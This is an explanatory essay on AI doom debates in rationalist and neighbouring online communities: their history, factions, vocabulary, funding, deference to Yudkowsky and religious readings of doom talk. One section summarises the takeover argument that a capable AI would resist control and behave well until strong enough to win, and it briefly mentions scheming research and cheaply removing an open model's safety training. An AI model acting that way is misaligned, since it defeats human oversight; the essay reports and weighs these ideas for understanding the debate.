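# AI doom discourse in rationalist and neighbouring online communities: prophecy, certainty, authority and public credibility

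## Who argues about AI doom online, and in what terms?

AI doom discourse is the running argument, most of it on forums, blogs and social media, over whether advanced artificial intelligence will kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. A doom claim is a claim that AI will do this, or may well do it. Most such claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mathematicians were already speculating about machines of that kind in the 1960s. The present vocabulary, the standard arguments and a good many of the participants come from the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the forum LessWrong and a few related blogs. (The name has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.)

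### From Overcoming Bias to Berkeley

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and decision theory, and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic errors people make when they weigh evidence. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily until 2009. His essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover probability, quantum physics, ethics and how to change one's mind. They repeatedly advise readers to follow Bayesian reasoning by treating a belief as a degree of confidence and adjusting it by the right amount when evidence comes in. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started a community site, LessWrong, with the essays as its initial content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. *History of Less Wrong* reports that some early users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's older mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome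 human biological limits.

AI was an early interest on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, nine years before the forum. *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, by the site's lead administrator, puts rationality first and presents AI as a very important topic to which members apply it. A commenter under the guide called this description fairly inaccurate, since most of the posts a newcomer sees are about AI. The guide also warns newcomers that members expect familiarity with ideas from the Sequences, much as people at a mathematics conference expect familiarity with calculus.

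A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers who answered a 2013 survey had found the site through Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015). In 2013 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular writers, launched the blog Slate Star Codex, and much of the audience followed him there. Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, opened in 2021. Other core members gradually left for projects and friendships in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, some people had declared the site dead by 2015–16. A team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and rebuilt it.

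Several of the community's organisations are now based in Berkeley, including MIRI and its 2012 spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Lightcone Infrastructure, also in Berkeley, runs LessWrong, the more technical AI Alignment Forum and a conference campus called Lighthaven. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and helped MIRI launch a book on AI extinction later that year.

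Fairly few people take part in these discussions. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew 5,975 respondents. LessWrong's 2023 survey drew 558, of whom three-quarters were cisgender men and two-thirds were atheists. Han's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist blogging, cites a 2024 survey of Alexander's readers in which 35 per cent called themselves "liberal", 30 per cent "social democratic" and about 20 per cent libertarian, although outsiders often assume the politics are libertarian. Respondents to all these surveys chose to take part, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

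The community's influence is harder to measure than its size. Lightcone claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers, but the claim deserves some discounting because it appears in an appeal for donations. Still, Han, who never joined the community and has largely tired of its writing, also places the people who went on to form the AI company Anthropic in these circles.

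### The argument for doom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, including building better AI, and that no known barrier prevents this. Developers train a very large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and systems with many different goals could behave well in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system would have reason to resist control even if it bore people no ill will. A system far more capable than people would succeed, perhaps after behaving well until it was strong enough. Because the loss would be permanent, people could not learn from the first failure as engineers usually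 do. They conclude that the likely result is extinction or a permanent loss of human control unless somebody first solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that some who make this case think the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder.

### The neighbours, and where they part company

AI safety researchers work on alignment in companies, universities and institutes. (The phrase "AI safety" once meant things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*.) Many of them accept that the danger is real but think careful work on actual systems can deal with it, and some do that work at the companies Yudkowsky wants to stop. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling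 with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" On this evidence, Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

Effective altruists try to calculate how a person can do the most good with money or a career. Their movement owes much to LessWrong. In a 2014 survey, 31 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism there, though the figure fell to 8.2 per cent by 2020. In a 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of 3,060 people, just over a fifth, called themselves effective altruists. The movement also spends on global health and farm animals, and many members would rather it stuck to those. Respondents in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* generally rated AI risk a less promising cause than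 some others.

Post-rationalists are people who left, or half left. They came to find the community dogmatic and too little interested in the parts of life that resist counting, but they share its friends and slang, and many people on this fringe call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Their quarrel is more with the culture than with any step of the doom argument. (A few splinter groups broke away far more bitterly, one of them with links to several killings.)

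PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, lobbies and demonstrates for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Stop AI, a smaller Bay Area group, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Rationalists had mostly worked on research and on persuading insiders, so the protest groups disagree with them about tactics and about how far to trust the companies.

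Accelerationists want AI to come faster. They tend to agree with Yudkowsky that very powerful systems are near, but to reject nearly everything that follows in the argument. Some call this view "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. The best-known accelerationist text is the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*, Andreessen counted "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the slogans of a "mass demoralisation campaign" against technology and life.

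Critics who put present harms first focus on biased software, exploited workers, surveillance and fake images. Many reject the first step of the doom argument as hype. The split became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but a group of researchers objected that it favoured speculative risks over harm the industry was already doing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) traced many of the complaints on both sides to one disagreement about how likely uncontrollable artificial agents are. People in the alignment camp generally think such agents will eventually be possible, while their critics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two camps still distrust AI companies about equally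 and support many of the same policies.

Some of these critics object to the community's ideas as a whole. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that in 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, likewise treats the promise and the threat of superintelligence as products of one set of beliefs. Bristow and colleagues report defenders' reply that the bundle conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. This reply seems right about the ideas, but it does less to answer a complaint about who gets heard and funded.

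The forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* argues that outsiders find the debate hard to follow because it has three sides, and on almost every important issue two of them unite against the third. "Doomers" and "realists" agree that AI poses serious risks which "boosters" play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely fast and that realists refuse to see it. This scheme has no obvious place for somebody like Hubinger, who fears extinction and works for a frontier AI company.

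### Four words

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People often don't say which catastrophe they mean, by what date or on what conditions. The omission matters even among specialists. In *2022 AI expert survey results* the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The survey's organiser later judged that wording ambiguous and added two questions about extinction itself, for which the medians were between 5 and 10 per cent.

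A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The same respondents' combined forecast was 2059 for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone with "short timelines" expects the given level soon. Timelines are separate from p(doom), so an accelerationist may have very short timelines and a p(doom) near zero.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. LessWrong users pride themselves on calibration, and the site administrator's guide recommends "a 1% chance or lower" over "extremely unlikely". Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known results, so it can't be done for forecasts of human extinction, which can happen only once.

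The term *doomer* is especially ambiguous. Ough applies it to people who argue that humanity faces a high risk of extinction from AI. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post from the effective altruism community, uses it only for those who place alignment at the hardest end of the scale. It calls those in the middle "worriers" and those who expect little trouble "dismissers". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could easily be called a doomer in a newspaper and a worrier on the forum.

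Two groups use "doomer" as an insult. The first is sceptics of superintelligence, such as Internet of Bugs, who writes in *AI Doomer Doublethink* as someone who puts present harms first and has no patience with other concerns. The second is people who want AI left alone. After Coxon resigned, the researcher Parker Thayer pointed to "AI doomer" accounts that had spread the news in its first minutes, and to funders they shared with AI companies. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) answered that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks, but granted that well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI. Both Thayer and Johnston write as partisans. The hostility also extends to neighbouring communities such as effective altruism. Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account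 linked to the US Department of War announced that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country."

### Four kinds of statement

People who say AI will kill everyone may be doing quite different things, and a sensible reply depends on which. The examples below are invented.

- A *forecast* names an event and a date, usually with a probability, so that somebody can score it later. "There is a 15 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system acting on its own will have killed at least 10,000 people." A single result says little about a forecast of 15 per cent. A long run of such forecasts says a lot about the forecaster.

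- A *conditional warning* has the form "if X is built, Y follows". "If a company builds an AI that improves itself faster than people can inspect it, people will lose control of it." The speaker need not expect anyone to build X, and usually hopes to prevent it. Until somebody does, critics can examine only the reasons, and if everyone heeds the warning nobody finds out whether it was true.

- An *inevitability claim* holds that an outcome will come whatever people choose. "Somebody will build superintelligence no matter what governments decide." This differs from a very confident forecast. A forecaster at 95 per cent may simply expect people to choose badly, and would lower the number if they began to choose well.

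- A *prophecy* is a warning whose force rests on the speaker's special insight. "I saw this before anyone else did, and I tell you the end is close, though most of you are not able to see it." One rough test is to imagine a stranger speaking the same words. If they lose all their force, they were prophecy in this sense. Scholars of religion use the word more broadly.

The labels apply to individual statements, and one speaker can make all four kinds in an interview. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an unhedged conditional warning. Hubinger's remark that AI "could" kill all humans fits none of the four labels, because it has no date, condition or number, and hardly any event would count against it. Small additions can change a statement's kind. Adding "and someone certainly will" to the book's title would make it an inevitability claim, which no longer gives anyone a reason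 to stop building.

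## How does a claim about AI doom gain standing inside these communities?

Few readers can work through the whole argument that AI may kill everyone, and there is no past case to compare it with. People therefore rely partly on other signs, such as how a post scored, who agrees with its author, and whether serious organisations fund work that assumes the claim is true. These signs have some value, because a claim that many careful people have read and endorsed is probably better than one nobody has looked at. They are less reliable when the endorsers were relying on the same signs.

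Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine this process in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a qualitative study that grew out of work at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. They treat effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about human extinction as having merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They look at four ways this community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models, while spending evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums.

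Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and it is fairly easy to see how. A forecast that human-level AI is ten years off gives a student a reason to change careers now. Some of those students later write papers that the next forecaster cites. A prize competition pays people to answer a question its sponsor already considers important, and the sponsor's judges decide which answers are good. On the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed more harshly described a community propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

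The same loop exists in fields that few people find suspicious. Cancer researchers, for example, also recruit students with alarming projections and have their own journals and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, so their account can't show whether people who fear extinction reinforce each other's beliefs more than their critics do.

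### Votes, vocabulary and money

LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down. Votes count for more when they come from people with more karma, the points users collect from earlier votes, so people whose past writing pleased the community have more say over what others see. The AI Alignment Forum is stricter. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, would-be members need "significant trust" from existing ones. They can earn it by posting a lot of good alignment work to LessWrong, but working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The system seems to reward effort and careful argument, but an outsider with a good objection starts with the least voting power.

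Vocabulary also separates insiders from outsiders. One LessWrong post argued that the danger of advanced AI lies in plans themselves. It said that if you drew a plan at random from all writable plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, "weighted by length, in any extant formal language", carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The post explained none of these terms. Such jargon saves time for people who know it, and some of it has no short equivalent. But readers who can't follow a claim can't easily object to it, and an objection in plain words may look naive to people who know the jargon.

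Jobs and grants probably matter more than either. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism and until recently called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small, close-knit group of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it's "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows.

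This can affect which claims do well even if everyone is honest. People are unlikely to apply if they find the case for catastrophe weak, and applicants who find it strong will meet mentors and funders who agree. Funding can also influence which topics people choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations go on inside a neural network) "misguided", and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers.

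Funders want projects that might help, so they probably favour people who think the danger is large but manageable over those who think nearly all current research is useless. Inside AI companies, there can be pressure against claims about AI's dangers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes a broader version of this complaint from the editors of the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, who argued that a small cohort of industrialists seems to limit what computer scientists can publish.

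### What people post, and whom they follow

To measure what LessWrong users write about AI risk, one group of researchers analysed 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. After reading about two dozen posts and comments closely, they settled on two categories. In "abstract" posts, users argue philosophically about a future AI that causes disaster by acting on its own. In "tangible" posts, they use evidence from existing systems and mostly discuss people who misuse them. A typical tangible post reported that one graphics processor and less than $200 were enough to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model.

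The researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each kind and had a program label every post by which set it resembled more. On a test sample of 40 posts, the program matched the agreed human labels 85 per cent of the time, while any two of the human coders agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The share of posts labelled tangible rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 39.5 per cent after it. A smaller shift in the same direction followed GPT-4's release in March 2023.

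The researchers concluded that the community had turned towards demonstrated dangers without splitting into camps. The first conclusion seems sound, although other things also changed in those months, probably including who was posting. The second is shakier. They report that, at the loosest setting, 94 per cent of posters had written posts of both kinds. But only 454 people wrote the 901 posts in the original collection, so nearly all of them would have had to write exactly two, one of each kind. Forums normally have a few heavy posters and many people who post once, so the figure probably doesn't measure what its description suggests. The study is also about what people chose to write, and the researchers did not report which kind of claim earned more votes.

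On X, people show whom they listen to by following them. An analyst on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning started from about 50 hand-picked accounts, found more through the accounts those followed, and ranked an account highly if other high-ranking accounts followed it. The analyst then had a language model summarise the views of each of the top 740 or so accounts, using about 400,000 posts, and sorted the summaries into five groups: the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment"; the "High P(doom)ers", who think superintelligence kills everyone by default; the "Frontier Capability Maximizers"; the "Open Source Democratizers"; and the "Paradigm Skeptics", who doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI. So even among accounts that one well-connected person considered central, the "High P(doom)ers" were one faction of several.

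The ranking depends heavily on those first 50 names. The analyst also excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and did not report having a person check the groupings. People also follow accounts they strongly dislike, so a follow doesn't always signal approval.

A companion analysis covered Bluesky and Truth Social, two networks favoured by the American left and right. GPT-5 extracted some 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each. The write-up gave the share of "very negative" claims about AI on Bluesky as 64 per cent. A commenter noticed that the chart seemed to show 15 per cent as "very negative" and 64 per cent as only "somewhat negative". The second analyst welcomed the correction and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but stood by the finding that hardly anyone on Bluesky was positive about AI. These maps are useful for orientation but are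 weak evidence about who believes whom.

### How a hundred people can share one mistake

Suppose people must take turns saying whether a claim about AI doom is true. Each has thought about it privately and reached an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Each also hears all the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own answer.

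In what economists call an information cascade, people speak in turn. The first speaker announces their own conclusion. The second in effect does too, because disagreeing with the first only produces a tie. If the first two agree, they outweigh any doubts the third may have, so the third sensibly sides with them. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's verdict and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards.

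The first two speakers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they disagree, their views cancel out, and the next two speakers start afresh. A cascade eventually begins, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5 per cent. That chance stays the same however many people follow. If a hundred people instead wrote down their private conclusions and counted them, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

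Each follower has good reason to join the cascade, since those who do are right 84.5 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for someone who ignores the others. But the group loses out because the followers' own evidence never reaches anyone else. An onlooker who counts a hundred people who agree as a hundred separate judgements will be far too confident, because in effect all the information came from two people.

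Even people who think for themselves can make the same mistakes if they have read the same things. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity with errors of similar size, and any two people's errors have correlation *r* (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). Their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about 3, independent people, and even a million would be equivalent to only about 3.3. One outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add more information than another thousand insiders.

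Both calculations are models with illustrative figures, the 70 per cent and the 0.3, and neither measures anything about LessWrong. Finding the real correlation between people's errors about doom would require knowing the right answer. The cascade model also leaves out the fact that forum users give reasons, argue back and change their minds. The arithmetic applies to sceptics too. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Presumably some of them had looked into it and others were going by what their colleagues thought.

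### Should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong, known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that readers were giving this verdict too much weight because it was Yudkowsky's. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and that people short of time are sensible to listen to someone like that. But he saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other clever person who had spent a lot of time on the subject. He worried especially about newcomers, and about "deference cascades", where people pick up a view from others who also got it secondhand.

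Garfinkel's evidence was a list of older predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident. Some had failed by their stated dates, such as the expectation that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. Others were about how AI would develop. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with little computing power writing a program that could rewrite itself and overtake everyone else almost at once. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments still had large gaps in the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky, by his own recollection, put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the list and that Yudkowsky has often warned people against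 deferring too much. He put his own estimate of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in per cent, which he called extremely high.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, downvoted Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought Garfinkel was judging him on the wrong skill. Ngo argued that people who never make big claims have no failed ones to list, and that on a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He saw deference as mainly useful for finding out which ideas deserve attention, and thought exact probabilities matter much less.

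Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that the probabilities matter for deciding where to spend money. Preventing a pandemic from ending humanity does no lasting good if AI ends it anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 99.99 per cent must therefore value such work at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone at 50 per cent would halve its value. Shah had the 99.99 per cent figure second-hand. Another participant said that Yudkowsky used such numbers for the chance of doom "without miracles", and guessed that his real estimate was around 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the pandemic work would still keep only a twentieth of its value, a tenth of what it keeps at 50 per cent.

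Ngo gave an example in which Yudkowsky assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the claims behind his research programme and Ngo assigns them 10 per cent. A funder who relies only on Ngo uses 0.1. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30 per cent of the weight and Ngo's figure 70 per cent, gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205, which only roughly doubles the value of funding the programme. Shah called this a crazy way to judge cost-effectiveness. By the same method, people who assign probabilities of 70 and 50 per cent to the case for deworming children could disagree about its value by a factor of only 1.4. Shah seems to have the better argument, because the probability that a theory is right doesn't determine how much good would follow if it were.

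Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, proposed asking what each worldview would advise, then dividing time and money among the recommendations instead of averaging the probabilities. Suppose one adviser thinks you will get into MIT and regret it, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance. Averaging their estimates of your chances and of how much you would like it gives a middling chance of a middling outcome, which is rosier than what either adviser believes. Both would tell you not to put much effort into applying. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but pointed out that the weight given to each worldview still matters, since cutting one's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. A commenter on the post thought the approach misguided, because most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things and so seldom conflict.

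Participants also disagreed about how much people were deferring to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel pointed out that "Death with Dignity" had caused a great stir without containing any substantial new argument. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard. Another doubted that many people had read them, and added that someone can read all the arguments and still defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them. A third cited Nate Soares as a separate, very capable person who had reached much the same estimate, but someone answered that Soares was unlikely to have become director of MIRI without agreeing. If so, his agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

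Garfinkel later conceded that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported", since he had never worked out how to weigh Yudkowsky's insights against his errors. He still held that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of it, because pioneers grow attached to their theories and some are early because they are overconfident. That seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Ngo said. Readers have good reason to start with Yudkowsky's work, but much less reason to rely on his probability estimates when making plans.

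### How closed is the community?

Critics usually say that people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly check each other's work. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff who live in the same few cities and often share offices, houses and partners. Many publish on LessWrong or as preprints, which go online before any outside review. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the standard machine-learning venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from this world keep rediscovering known methods. Other critics have compared research on "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what their animals did.

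Some of this is true of machine learning in general. Researchers with all kinds of views post preprints, and overworked reviewers have begun handing papers to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". That is a fair reason to publish before review, but not to skip review altogether.

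There is little hard evidence on outside checking. In a pilot study reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in some depth. The sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person coded the papers. New papers can rarely cite replications of their own results, and the pilot included no mainstream papers for comparison.

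Members often disagree in public, and readers often reward them for it. Among the posts that link to Garfinkel's essay, one explaining its author's hesitation about high levels of near-term AI risk scored 206 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" scored 110 on LessWrong. A third, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong", scored 47 on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. LessWrong readers will apparently upvote disagreement with Yudkowsky, the site's founder, though perhaps only if they accept its tone.

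These disagreements have limits. Garfinkel, one of the milder voices on the size of the risk, wrote that the community no longer argued much about whether to take AI risk seriously, and now argued about how probable it was. People who find the idea silly mostly leave or never join. Garfinkel suspected that this makes the average estimate of the risk too high, even among people who have studied the question. Debate among those who stay cannot correct for that, so the charge of insularity seems largely justified on this point.

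The habit of stating probabilities can prevent the cascade described above, in which everyone says only yes or no. Suppose the third speaker has heard two people say yes and gives a number instead. That number should be 70 per cent if the speaker's own thinking points to no, and 93 per cent if it points to yes. Listeners can tell the two apart, so they learn what the speaker privately thinks and the cascade doesn't start. This works only if people know how much of each number is the speaker's own judgement. Ngo feared circles in which everyone defers to opinions that were themselves formed by deferring. Speakers could help by saying what they would think if they had heard nobody else, but people seldom include that when they state a p(doom).

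Betting is supposed to penalise careless claims, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct if it does. The sceptic can instead pay at once and get more back if humanity survives. Suppose a worried person takes £100 now and owes £200 in ten years unless everyone is dead. Ignoring interest, the deal favours anyone who puts the chance of extinction within the decade above 50 per cent. But £100 doubles in ten years at about 7 per cent interest, so the deal would also suit a complete sceptic who needed a loan at that rate. Bets work much better on nearer questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by a given date.

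## Is talk of AI doom a form of prophecy?

People who call someone a prophet of AI doom usually mean it as an insult, implying that the person claims to see the future and is wrong about it. Scholars of religion use the word for someone who does more than predict. The prophets of the Hebrew Bible spoke in the name of a god to people living through war, exile and foreign rule. They explained what had gone wrong, warned what would follow and told their listeners how to behave.

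Scholars also use the term "apocalypticism" for a worldview in which a few people learn a hidden truth about the coming end or transformation of the world and warn everyone else. An apocalypse in this sense needn't be bad. In the ancient texts, a better world usually follows the destruction, and the first scholar to apply the idea to AI at length was writing about optimists.

### Heaven, despair and the robots

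In a 2008 article and a 2010 book, Robert Geraci used the term "apocalyptic AI" for ideas he found in popular science by roboticists and AI researchers such as Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes his definition of apocalypticism, in which believers see the world as split in two, feel alienated in it, and expect a radically new world that will end the split and where they will live in purified bodies. Ancient Jews and Christians under hostile rule waited for God to bring this about. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, which in Geraci's reading was guaranteed by evolution instead of God.

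Doom claims fit this definition poorly, because if AI kills everyone, nobody enters a new world in any kind of body. The fit is better if we also count what many of the same people hope for if AI goes well, which can include curing all disease and settling other planets. How well the definition fits therefore depends largely on how much of a speaker's outlook we count.

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who wrote about a scare on LessWrong in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), also did fieldwork among people with such expectations. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference of 50 to 60 people at a British university, and read LessWrong without joining in. She calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety", in which she records moments of fear, notes the form they take and asks how the surrounding culture shaped them. Her example of hope was the conference, where speakers wanted technology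 to remove suffering from human nature. When she remarked that their search for the ultimate ground of morality sounded a bit like talk about a god, they strongly denied it.

Singler's example of despair was LessWrong. Twitter users had responded to a 2018 video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles with jokes about *The Terminator* and pleas to "Kill it now". LessWrong users wrote long philosophical arguments instead, but Singler thinks they had a similar fear. She adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as "matter out of place" to suggest that AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they did not expect one. She also argues that both hopeful and despairing stories criticise how people live now and call on them to act. People will miss this if they ask only whether the prediction came true, or how believers coped when it didn't (the subject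 of the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*).

### Reading interviews like scripture

Lagerkvist and colleagues, a media scholar, a Hebrew Bible scholar and a philosopher of technology, searched more widely. They started with people who featured heavily in the international press in 2023, then followed leads back about ten years and forward into 2024. They read tweets, books, interviews, magazine features and news reports. Their speakers include Yudkowsky; Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer who now fears the technology; Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run AI companies; and the optimists Kurzweil and Andreessen.

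They read this material closely, as biblical scholars read scripture. They first looked for recurring images and phrases, then asked what purpose these served. They argue that the speakers follow a biblical pattern without meaning to, because it is so familiar in their culture. They call this "prophetic memory".

Speakers who fit the prophetic pattern come forward in a time of crisis, offer both doom and rescue, and want their listeners to change course. They talk about the future as something they see, and two of the Hebrew words for a prophet mean roughly "seer". Other people treat them as having knowledge that ordinary citizens lack, although it comes from technical expertise and not from a god. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for instance, warns that mishandled AI might extinguish consciousness and leave the universe in "utter darkness". Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this with Jeremiah,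 who looked to the heavens and saw no light there.

That parallel is striking, but others are much weaker. One of their examples of "seeing" is Altman telling an interviewer that, with the language models "we'll see in the coming years", Google search will face a serious challenger. They admit this may sound commonplace but reply that it matters who is speaking. Perhaps it does, but then the words themselves aren't evidence of prophecy. Harari denies being a prophet, and they point out that the prophet Amos did too, so it is hard to think of anything a speaker could say that wouldn't fit the pattern.

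The way they gathered their material also limits what they can conclude. They searched partly for texts that mentioned AI together with the apocalypse, doomsday or end times, which would turn up apocalyptic language however rare it was. They had no comparison group of, say, epidemiologists or central bankers, who also make public predictions in crises. They say they weren't attempting a full survey. Their examples show that some prominent people talk like this, but not how common it is or whether AI attracts more of it than other subjects do. They suspect that the mixture of doom and rescue also attracts investment, but the wording alone can't show whether it does.

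Journalists supply some of the apocalyptic language. In 2024 Yudkowsky told Tom Lamont of the Guardian that, if forced to put probabilities on it, he would say humanity's remaining timeline looked "more like five years than 50", and could be two or ten. It was Lamont who told readers to think of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

These studies also cover optimists, which makes it hard to use the comparison against doom claims alone. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres, one of the two people who coined TESCREAL, sees those who fear superintelligence and those who want to speed it up as members of the same futuristic faith. On this view, their quarrel may be a "clash of eschatologies", meaning a clash between rival doctrines about how the world ends. If sharing that faith discredits people, it discredits those who expect catastrophe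 and those who expect abundance equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

### Roko's Basilisk

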